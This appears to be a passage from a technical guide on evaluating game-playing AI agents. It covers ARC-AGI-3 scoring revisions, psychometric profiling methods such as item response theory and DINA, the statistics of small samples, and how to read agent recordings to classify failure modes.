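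At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions that any player had needed to complete it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation replaced this with the *upper median* on 14 April 2026. This is the middle action count among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number did.

The foundation changed the baseline because the old one, set by one of the fastest players, could depend on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was shorter. Anyone who chose the longer one could no longer match the lowest number of actions, even with perfect play afterwards, and so scored lower because of bad luck.

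On the same day, the foundation raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. It had seen players easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because they got no credit for being faster on the others. The foundation still says that a score of 100% means an AI has matched or beaten the median human on every level. This is no longer quite true, because an agent can now make up for being slower on one level by being faster on others.

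The new baseline makes no difference on the hardest levels, because the upper median is still the second-best result when only two or three people complete a level. This is true of the final level, which has the largest weight, in five of the 25 public games. In r11l, by contrast, the baseline moved from second place to sixth.

### Why the order of the models changed

When the foundation launched the benchmark, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was in first place. The revised paper, dated 20 April, puts Claude Opus 4.6 first:

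| Model | Launch | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new rules can't explain all of this. The upper median is never lower than the second-best result, and the limit on a level's score went up, so rescoring the same run on the same games can't lower its score. Yet GPT-5.4's score fell, and rounding doesn't explain why, because 0.26% rounds to 0.3%. Grok 4.20's rise is also hard to explain, since a run that completes no levels scores zero whatever the baseline is.

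Rescoring could account for part of Claude Opus 4.6's rise. The baseline on the levels the model completed would have to be 41% higher to double its score. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that baselines rose by 11.3% across 15 public games that the foundation republished on 14 April. A rise of that size would increase the score for the same play by about 24%, taking Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to 0.31%. This estimate is rough because some of the 11.3% came from changes to the games themselves, and the models' official scores come from the semi-private games.

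So the runs or the games must have changed as well as the rules. The foundation may have retested the models or revised some of the semi-private games, as it did the public ones. It says the new rules raised scores by about 0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI, but none of these four models gained that much.

The order meant little in any case. In a set of 55 games, an agent scores 0.26% if it matches the baseline on the first two levels of one six-level game and completes nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about that much. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, later scored 0.18% according to ARC Prize, but a difference this small is weak evidence that the newer model was worse.

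### The cost of experimenting

An agent has to try things to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, and RHAE counts a useful experiment the same as a wasted move. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. One player took an object in bp35 for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games and tried to use it. The attempt failed and did not advance the level, but it led the player to drop a wrong theory.

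Action counts can't identify such moves. Liu and colleagues point out that a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or clinging to a false belief. They also found that people explored without a definite hypothesis more often than language-model agents did. Telling an agent to save actions may therefore discourage a kind of exploration that people do when they learn.

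The foundation answers that people had to explore too, and the baseline includes their exploratory moves. An agent can experiment as much as a typical successful player without penalty. The penalty for experimenting more than that depends mostly on the level.

Suppose an agent uses three times the baseline on level 1 of the five-level game because it tests every object it sees. If it then earns the maximum on the other four levels, it still scores 100%. If it does the same extra testing on level 5 instead, its score falls to 80%. This is a weakness of the formula, because later levels can introduce new mechanics, and an agent may have good reason to experiment with them.

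The size of the penalty is also a choice. In the forum post *momom2's shortform*, momom2 argues that the foundation had no good reason to square the ratio and that the human baseline is noisy. The foundation did give a reason, to separate near-human play from much less efficient play, but that doesn't justify squaring over other exponents. Without squaring, Agent B would score 63% and Agent A would still score 40%. With a cube, Agent B would fall to 25%. The two agents tie only because of the exponent, so the tie isn't evidence that they are equally able.

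An agent may experiment well and still score poorly on efficiency. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to a text format. In that format, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Some of the model's wasted moves in the original games may therefore have come from trouble with the grid. However, the conversion had to change some of the spatial puzzles, so it may also have made the games easier.

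Whether a score should penalize extra actions depends on what the tester wants to know. A robot that can break things should learn from few trials, so counting its actions makes sense. If trials are cheap and harmless, completion and total cost are more useful measures. RHAE doesn't count computation, so if an agent simulates thousands of moves in its own code before making one, only the move it makes counts toward its score.

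### Efficiency of models that understand the game

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra and other frontier models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood how a game worked. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. Before launch, the foundation had expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions. It thought that a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration than a person.

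If this pattern is general, frontier models resemble Agent A much more than Agent B, and they lose most of their points on levels they never finish. The results in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* fit this pattern. But a model's understanding is hard to judge separately from its play. If a tester infers that a model understood a game because it finished quickly, the finding is true by definition. A stronger test would ask the model to predict the effects of its next moves, then check whether accurate predictions go with efficient play.

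Measuring efficiency still helps expose brute-force search, which ARC Prize says needs many more actions than people do. It is less useful for comparing the best agents, because the score stops rising once an agent is about 7% more efficient than the baseline. *Witness* therefore also reports uncapped scores. NVIDIA's AVO system scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline, but an agent that only matched the baseline on every level would also have scored 100%.

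## Turning results on many games into a profile of abilities

The pattern of an agent's wins and losses across games might show which ability holds it back, which its overall score does not. For example, an agent that loses mostly games that require a good memory may have a poor memory. A *profile* summarises such patterns by estimating each ability separately.

### Labelling what each game demands

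To build a profile, a tester first needs to know what each game demands. Ying, Truong and colleagues rated their 100 rebuilt App Store and Steam games from 0 to 5 on each of seven abilities: visual processing, coordination, memory, planning, learning hidden rules, physical reasoning and social reasoning. A written guide gives an example for most ratings. For memory, clicking when a light turns green rates 0, a card game of matching pairs rates 2, and a maze that shows only the player's surroundings rates 3.

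Three of the researchers rated every game separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final ratings. They measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81 overall but ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 for individual abilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends at least 0.67 even for exploratory work, so agreement on at least one ability was too low. The discussion may have improved the final ratings, but alpha measures only the agreement before it.

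The researchers then averaged the scores of seven models over the games that demand each ability. The averages were lowest for memory, planning and learning hidden rules. They also grouped the games by their highest-rated ability:

| Highest-rated ability | Games | Average model score (median human = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
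| No single highest | 29 | 4.7 |
| Learning hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

Much of this profile is based on very few games. Social reasoning ranks last because of a single game. Memory is missing because it is not the main demand of any game, so low scores on games that need memory could come from their other demands. The researchers tried to separate the abilities with a regression, which estimates the effect of each demand while holding the others fixed, but the results were not robust. They present the group averages as descriptive only.

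### Item response theory

Averages also ignore difficulty. If the planning games happen to be harder than the visual games, low planning scores don't show that a model plans badly. *Item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each game and the ability of each agent together. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which the probability that agent i wins game j is

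P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the agent's ability and bⱼ is the game's difficulty. An agent has a 50% chance of winning a game whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one point above the difficulty.

Because agents and games share one scale, a tester can compare agents that played different games. Suppose two agents each win half their games, but one played games of difficulty 1 and the other games of difficulty −1. Their abilities are then about 1 and −1, so in a game of difficulty 0 the first would have a 73% chance of winning and the second a 27% chance. The tester can tell which set of games is harder only if other agents played both sets.

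The method adds less when every agent plays every game equally often. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of software security, 11 agents made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, and the estimated abilities ranked them in the same order as their plain success rates. The four best agents had overlapping intervals even after 1,000 attempts each. The model still allowed agents to be compared with tasks. It placed 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent is expected to fail each of them more than half the time.

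A common extension multiplies θᵢ − bⱼ by a third number, the game's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of winning rises with ability. A game that strong and weak agents win equally often has a discrimination near zero, so it is of little use for measuring ability.

The scale's units have no meaning of their own, but *BRIDGE* (2026) gives them one by tying a task's difficulty to the time a person needs for it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) points out that many major agent benchmarks don't publish results for each task, so outsiders often can't apply the method.

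A single ability number also can't show that an agent is strong in one area and weak in another. Multidimensional versions give each agent several numbers, but these need not correspond to recognisable skills. Rotating the axes, like the grid on a map, changes the numbers but not the predictions. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a model several times to 3,811 language models' answers to 9,523 questions. The language models' positions on a given dimension had a correlation of about zero between fits, and only 0.10 to 0.43 even after the best possible rotation. With a different method that ties each dimension to a named skill, the correlation rose to 0.96.

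### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

That method belongs to a family called *cognitive diagnosis models*, which start from a table of the skills each game requires. The table is called a *Q-matrix*. It has a row for each game, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the game needs the skill. Here is one for three invented games:

| Game | Memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 0 |
| Sorting puzzle | 0 | 1 |
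| Treasure hunt | 1 | 1 |

The *DINA* model, which *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks, assumes that an agent either has a skill or lacks it. The name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", because a player needs all the listed skills to win, apart from some luck:

- An agent that has every skill the game needs wins with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip.
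- An agent that lacks at least one of those skills wins with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

Let s be 0.1 and g be 0.2 in all three games. Suppose an agent wins the maze and loses the other two games. An agent with memory but no planning would produce this result with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. If all four profiles were equally likely beforehand, dividing each probability by their sum, 0.729, gives the chance that the agent has that profile:

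| Profile | Wins maze | Wins puzzle | Wins hunt | Probability of the result | Chance of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.128 | 18% |
| Memory only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.576 | 79% |
| Planning only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1% |

Now suppose that all three games need both skills. An agent with only memory, only planning, or neither then has the same 0.2 chance of winning each game. After one win and two losses, each of these three profiles has a 33% chance, and a thousand more games of the same kind could not distinguish them. The tester would know that the agent lacks at least one skill, but not whether to work on its memory or its planning. To find out, they need a game that requires one skill without the other.

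Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, which used 19,535 test questions. They began with 18 abilities and dropped two because the AI models that rated the questions gave conflicting ratings for those two. They then merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded a lot of one ability tended to demand a lot of others.

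The table itself may be wrong. According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), drawing it up by hand is the main barrier to using these models widely in education. Arda and colleagues had a language model list the skills behind each question, then grouped the 13,276 resulting phrases into 100 skills. Three people checked 780 pairings of a skill with a question and accepted 83.6% of them. They checked whether the question needed the listed skill, but not whether the list had left one out. If the sorting puzzle also requires good eyesight and the table omits it, the model will give a low planning score to an agent that plans well but misreads the puzzle. Refitting the model won't expose the error, because every fit uses the same table.

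DINA also assumes that strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. This is often false, since an agent with a poor memory may get by if it plans to take notes. For each ability, Prunty and colleagues subtract the game's demand from the agent's level to get a margin. Suppose the margins are +2 for planning and −2 for memory. If the two skills can fully compensate for each other, the chance of success depends on the average margin, which is 0, and the agent has a 50% chance, leaving other influences aside. If the weakest skill decides the outcome, the margin is −2 and the chance is 12%. Prunty and colleagues use a formula with one adjustable setting that moves between these extremes. They chose its value by testing how well the formula recovered the known abilities of artificial agents.

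### Two earlier designs

Another way to separate skills is to build a small game around each one. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), from DeepMind, does this for agents that learn by trial and error. The suite, known as bsuite, charts an agent's results across seven capabilities. A game can count towards more than one capability. For example, balancing a pole on a moving cart counts towards three.

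In bsuite's memory test, the agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 on the first step and has to repeat it on the last. The researchers varied the number of steps from 1 to 100. Two agents without a working memory failed as soon as there was more than one step. A third, A2C, did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that, because its training method carried corrections back through only 30 steps. Since only the length changed between versions of the test, the sharp drop at 30 pointed to this cause. An average over all the lengths would have hidden the drop.

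The exploration test, called deep sea, is a square grid with N rows. The agent moves down one row at each step and receives a small penalty whenever it moves right, but it gets the large reward only if it moves right every time. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten rows. Only the agent built for exploration handled large grids.

bsuite's memory test should be trivial for a language model that can reread its full history, but varying one demand at a time is still applicable. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) takes a similar approach, using small grid games to test models that read both text and images. It warns that no task measures only one ability, so a designer can only make the intended ability the dominant one.

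Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, modelled how tasks draw on several abilities at once. They used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for rewards in a 3D arena. For each of 69 tasks, they recorded the reward's size, its distance, and whether it lay to one side of the agent or behind it. A statistical model called a *measurement layout* then used each agent's wins and losses to estimate its navigation, its vision, any preference for left or right, and how erratic it was. The model multiplies the probability that the agent navigates well enough by the probability that it sees well enough, because neither skill can make up for a lack of the other.

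Item response theory estimates a game's difficulty from the results of many agents. In a measurement layout, the tester specifies each game's demands, so one agent can be profiled without data on any others. This is convenient when new AI systems keep appearing.

With only 69 tasks, the estimates were rough. One agent that succeeded 54% of the time had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the profiles still predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agents' average success rates did.

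The researchers also ran a blind test. One team created the results of 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and the other tried to work out the abilities from them. The tasks tested *object permanence*, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was good at finding a single weak skill. It failed to spot agents that imitated object permanence by going to the place where they had last seen the reward. Another agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. A profile can show only the causes of failure that its designer thought to include in the model, and this model had no entry for cups. The agent's profile therefore wrongly showed that it lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the other object-permanence tasks.

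Later work made the demands easier to collect. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced general guides for rating the demands of benchmark questions. Ying, Truong and colleagues modelled their own guides on these, and Prunty and colleagues combined the approach with measurement layouts.

The method did less well in a contest where language-model agents had to negotiate and cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) found that measurement layouts predicted new scores about as well as a simple linear regression and worse than XGBoost, a general-purpose machine-learning method. For some agents, every method did worse than guessing the agent's average score. The researchers therefore published profiles only for agents whose layout explained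 at least 35% of the variation in new scores. This rule is sensible, since there is little reason to trust a profile that can't predict an agent's new scores.

### Why a profile needs more data than a ranking

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games in *DiG-bench*, or 71%. If we treat these games as a random sample of similar games, its true win rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard 95% interval for a win rate p over n games is

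(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If an agent wins 50 of 70 games, the 95% Wilson interval for its win rate is about 60% to 81%. If a profile divides those games equally among seven abilities, each estimate is based on only ten games. Seven wins in ten gives an interval of about 40% to 89%, so the agent could be seriously weak or considerably strong in that ability.

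Looking for the lowest of several estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of winning any game, whichever ability the game tests. If it plays ten games for each of seven abilities, there is a 68% chance that it wins five or fewer for at least one ability, which a tester could easily mistake for a weakness. Estimating each ability to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 games per ability, or 560 in all.

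Arda and colleagues also found that a small sample of a new model's answers predicted its benchmark score better than its skill profile. With 100 randomly chosen answers, their score predictions were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 points with all 7,618 answers. But the skill estimates from those 100 answers had a correlation of only 0.45 with the estimates from the full set. Choosing each question based on the previous answers raised the correlation to 0.53.

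Ten games can be too few even to rank models. On the ten rebuilt games that Ying, Truong and colleagues made public, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a score of 9.0 (interval 4.1 to 18.9). On all 100 games, GPT-5.2 came first with 8.3 (interval 5.9 to 11.3), but the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

#### Repeated runs

Playing the same games again is not as good as playing new ones. If an agent plays n games r times each, the standard error of its win rate is

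√(B/n + W/(n·r)).

B is the variance in an agent's chance of winning from game to game, and W is the average variance between runs of the same game. Repeating runs of the same games reduces only the error due to W. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of winning half the games and a 50% chance of winning the rest, so that B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. One run on each of 70 games gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points in the average win rate, while seven runs on each of ten games give 8.0. If the agent always wins some games and always loses the others, W is zero and repeated runs don't reduce the standard error.

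Repeated runs are still the right choice when the question is about one game. After a single loss, a tester can't distinguish an agent that never wins the game from one that wins half the time. Most results in *DiG-bench* come from a single run of each game, so they are better evidence about a model's overall win rate than about its ability at any one game.

*DiG-bench* averages repeated runs when it compares models, but when it reports which games Gemini 3.1 Pro can beat, it counts a game as beaten if the model won any run. Counting any win favours agents that play inconsistently, as does reporting the better of two runs.

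#### Paired comparisons

Two agents that play the same games can be easier to compare than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Suppose one wins 50 of 70 games and the other wins 43. Their intervals, 60% to 81% and 50% to 72%, overlap. But the tester can ignore games that both agents win or both lose, because those don't help show which agent is better. If the first agent alone won eight games and the second alone won one, a split at least that uneven would occur only 4% of the time between equally good agents. If the split were 17 to 10, the totals would still differ by seven games, but a split at least that uneven would occur 25% of the time. Readers can't make this comparison if a benchmark publishes only total scores.

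### Whether a subscore adds anything

A *subscore* is a score on part of a test, such as the planning games. It can be less informative about planning than the total score, because the total rests on many more games and the same agents tend to be good at everything. The statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test for this in 2008. A subscore adds information if

R_sub > c² · R_total.

R is a score's *reliability*, the share of the variation between agents that reflects real differences rather than chance, and c is the correlation between the agents' true planning ability and their true overall ability. Suppose the planning subscore has a reliability of 0.50, the total has a reliability of 0.85, and c is 0.9. The total's reliability times c² is then 0.69, which is higher than 0.50, so the total predicts an agent's planning ability better than the planning subscore does. If c were 0.6, the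 product would be 0.31 and the subscore would be worth reporting.

Dividing a test by subject doesn't always produce useful subscores. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) studied 29 models' answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test with eight subject areas. The subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers, and one general ability accounted for most of the differences between models. The researchers conclude that the subject scores don't measure distinct abilities. A broad label can also cover more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* found evidence of two distinct abilities within planning alone.

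Ying, Truong and colleagues checked their profiles by comparing them with other benchmarks. Across their seven models, the planning ranking correlated at 0.82 with results on a planning benchmark, and the correlations for five other abilities ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. However, the models' overall ranking correlated at 0.94 with a general index of AI ability, so the ability rankings could match the benchmarks just because some models are better at everything. A stronger check would test whether the planning ranking matches planning benchmarks better than it matches memory or vision benchmarks.

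Haberman's test describes a group of agents, and one agent can still have a weakness that the others lack. For instance, an agent whose harness drops old observations may lose memory games that equally strong agents win. To notice this, a tester needs enough memory games, including some that require few other abilities.

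## Reading recorded play to find failure modes

A profile can show which kinds of game an agent tends to lose, but not what went wrong in them. For that, a tester has to read the trajectories. It is easy to do this badly, because someone who already suspects a cause can find examples of it in almost any long recording. A careful reading has six steps:

1. Check that the agent really failed.
2. Write down a strategy that wins the game.
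3. Mark where the agent's play departs from that strategy.
4. Group similar departures.
5. Have a second reader label the same recordings without seeing the first reader's labels.
6. Count how often each kind of failure occurs.

In May 2026, ARC Prize carried out most of these steps on 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

Testers with thousands of recordings have to choose which ones to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends a mix of short and long runs, runs that hit an error or a limit, and wins that look too quick, since the agent may have found a shortcut. Reading five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be more useful than reading the whole run. A tester who wants to estimate how common each failure is also needs a random sample, because runs chosen for being unusual will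 make rare failures look common.

### Checking that the loss is real

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recordings of agents browsing the web or operating ordinary software, which five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected the result. In the other seven the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

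| Benchmark | What the checker looks at | Failures audited | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 10 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page contents | 23 | 5 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Match with a reference answer | 23 | 5 |

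Two language models and two groups of people labelled the same 104 recordings, and the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the labeller. Even the lowest figure is high enough to distort a study of why agents fail, because a reader who doesn't check the verdicts first will look for the agent's mistake in runs where it made none.

Games with exact win conditions avoid much of this problem. A computer-use benchmark describes a task in words and checks it with a separate program, whose criteria for success may not match the description. In a game, the program that applies the rules also determines whether the player has won, so a win by an unexpected route still counts. Checking an exact state is not enough by itself. OSWorld and WorkArena both check exact states, yet OSWorld's checkers rejected eight valid solutions. WorkArena had no errors in 24 cases,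 but its true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

A recorded loss in a game can still be misleading. A bug may make a level unwinnable, so the ARC Prize Foundation has people complete every level first. A connection error or a time limit may end a run that the agent could have won. Testers also can't rely on the game's rules to judge goals they add themselves. In NetHack, for example, an automatic check for finding the Oracle accepted a hallucinated one. Dong and colleagues did not look for false successes like this because they audited only failures.

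### Finding where play went wrong

The corridor game from the first section shows why a reader needs a reference strategy. The player has six actions and has to stop on the star in cell 3. Starting in cell 4, a competent player goes EAST twice without seeing a star, then goes WEST and stops. The forgetful agent goes EAST six times. It first departs from the reference strategy at the third action. After the fourth, it could still win by going WEST and stopping, but the fifth makes the loss certain.

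Readers could reasonably choose the third, fifth or sixth action as the point where the agent failed, so they need to agree on a definition before they start. The first uncorrected departure from the reference is usually the most useful choice for repair, because it is closest to the cause. But it doesn't identify the cause, since the stubborn agent departs at the same action for a different reason.

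An agent that doesn't know the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to experiment, so its early moves will seldom match those of someone who knows the solution. The reader should therefore count a departure from that solution as an error only if the agent had already seen enough to do better, and should not count a different route that also wins.

#### How often a single step decides the outcome

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how often a failed run includes a step that makes success impossible. They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, and success depends on the final contents of a database. Their program replayed each failed run and checked after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. They call the step that first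 made this impossible the *decisive step*.

The agent reached a point where it could no longer complete the task in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the others, it stopped while it could still have completed the task. The share of failures with such a point was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the shop, with the same model playing the agent in both. On other benchmarks, the share was as high as 87.4%.

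When a failure has no decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up. This is usually the last step, so the labels are very easy to guess. On three of their sets of failures, a rule that always picks the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the recordings, scored lower on all three because it tended to pick an earlier cause. Another model's accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85% once it was told in the prompt that the give-up point counted as decisive, so most of its apparent errors there came from using a different definition. On failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

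Naagarajan and Streif therefore report how much a method gains over the best rule of this kind:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos.

Acc(f) is the share of labels that method f gets right. A_pos is the share that a reader would get right by always picking the first, middle or last step, whichever works best. If a method finds 90% of the labelled steps but always picking the last step finds 96%, L is −6 percentage points. On one half of Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, always picking the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Published methods range from 12.5%, which is below that baseline, to 51.6%, about 36 points above it.

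Games that let the player undo moves or restart a level, as ARC-AGI-3 does, are likely to have few decisive steps. An agent can make a serious mistake on its tenth move and still win on its hundredth, so the point of no return may be only the moment it ran out of actions. One failure can also contain several errors. In TRAIL, another collection that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% of the recordings had more than one marked error, and the average was about four. Anyone reading a recording should mark every error and then say which one they think mattered most.

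### What ARC Prize found in 160 replays

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games, so ARC Prize could learn little from the scores alone. Its staff collected the models' recorded runs and reasoning from the public games and wrote a winning strategy for each game. They then had two AI coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, compare the reasoning with the strategy and look for failures. The next step was to look for patterns across each model's games, and then across the two models. Finally, a person checked the findings.

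ARC Prize reported three failure modes, the most common being "true local effect, false world model", in which a model identifies what an action does but not what it is for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours or dips paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce a picture shown in the corner.

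In the second failure mode, a model mistakes the game for one it knows from its training data. In ls20, the player transforms a symbol until it matches another. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for the brick-breaking game Breakout and used actions to test things that matter only in Breakout.

The third failure mode is winning a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleports the active character, but the first level was forgiving enough that the model still won in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. A progress score counts the first win, so it can overstate what an agent has learned.

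These three categories overlap because the first describes what the agent failed to infer, the second where its wrong idea came from, and the third when the trouble became visible. The false belief about clicking in ka59, for example, is also a false world model, and an agent might have taken it from another game. Counts would therefore depend on the rule for choosing a category. Dong and colleagues label each unsuccessful run by the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful. Under that rule, the ka59 failure would count as a false world model formed on the first level. ARC Prize's article gives no counts, so it is hard to judge how dominant the first failure mode was.

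The name of the second category also contains a causal claim, that the error came from training data. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) avoids this by instructing readers to name the kind of behaviour and leave the reason for later. It also forbids labels that readers could have written before opening the recording. "Compares the game to Breakout" would be a safer label than "wrong abstraction from training data", because two readers could check it without agreeing on the cause.

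#### A wrong theory and no theory

ARC Prize also found that the two models failed differently. Opus 4.7 quickly discovered how a game responded, then settled on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. In cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape by step 23, but by step 60 it was clicking in pursuit of a progress meter that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but didn't stick with it. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, it described the mirror effect but then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

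This is the most useful finding in the study because the two problems need different remedies. Opus 4.7 would need something to make it reconsider its theory, while GPT-5.5 would need to choose a theory and plan with it. Both models scored below half a percent, so comparing their scores would not have shown this difference.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that may have the same fault as Opus 4.7. The agent writes a program that simulates the game and uses it to plan its moves. As a possible explanation for some failures, the paper suggests that the agent commits too early to a wrong program. It proposes keeping several rival programs and choosing actions that could prove the current one wrong. This agent used a very different harness from ARC Prize's, so if the explanation is right, settling on a wrong theory may not be peculiar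 to ARC Prize's set-up.

A reader should also look at games the agent won. If GPT-5.5 compares games to Breakout just as often on levels it wins as on levels it loses, the comparison probably isn't what makes it lose. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labelled errors in 500 successful runs as well as in failed ones, using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. Hiding the outcome matters because a reader who knows a run failed will tend to see its odd moves as mistakes. Comparisons between won and lost games should also account for length, since a longer run has room for more errors of every kind.

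### Agreement between readers

A second reader shows whether the categories are clear enough for someone else to use. The usual measure for two readers is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often they agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The scale is the same as for Krippendorff's alpha.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided which of 17 kinds of error each recording contained. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but kappa was only 0.47. Most recordings contain few of the 17 errors, so both people answered "no" most of the time. The two figures imply that they would have agreed on about 75% of the decisions by chance. Their actual agreement was about 12 points higher, a little under half of the 25 points by which they could have exceeded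 chance.

Cohen's kappa is suitable only when the same two readers label every item. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger panels in which every item has the same number of readers, and Krippendorff's alpha when some labels are missing. Caban's survey included 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

Readers tend to agree more about whether an agent failed than about why. In Dong and colleagues' audit, agreement between the two language models had a kappa of 0.71 on whether the verdict was right, but 0.41 on the type of failure. *BenchTrace* (2026), which had two models label failures in six kinds of task, reports kappas between 0.23 and 0.64 for the type of failure. Agreement was lowest on BabyAI and on the text adventures in Jericho, which had the most complicated lists of failure types. A person settled the two models'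 disagreements.

Annotators often disagree because the boundaries between categories are unclear. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) attributes much of its low initial agreement, a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, to this problem. Repetition is a typical case. In one of Dong and colleagues' recordings, an agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". They classify repetition as a planning failure if the agent cannot think of anything else to try, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action did nothing. The distinction is sensible, but the 27 clicks would look the same in both cases.

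Readers can at least count the symptom reliably, because a short script can find every place where an agent repeats an action and the observation stays the same. Dong and colleagues suggest this check for computer-use agents but warn that a slow-loading page would trigger it by mistake. ARC-AGI-3 has no such delays, because nothing changes between turns.

High agreement can also be misleading. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had two people label each of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. Both people started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. If both left most of the draft unchanged, they would agree even where it was wrong. The person who checked ARC Prize's findings also started from a model's analysis, and the article doesn't report a second, independent reading.

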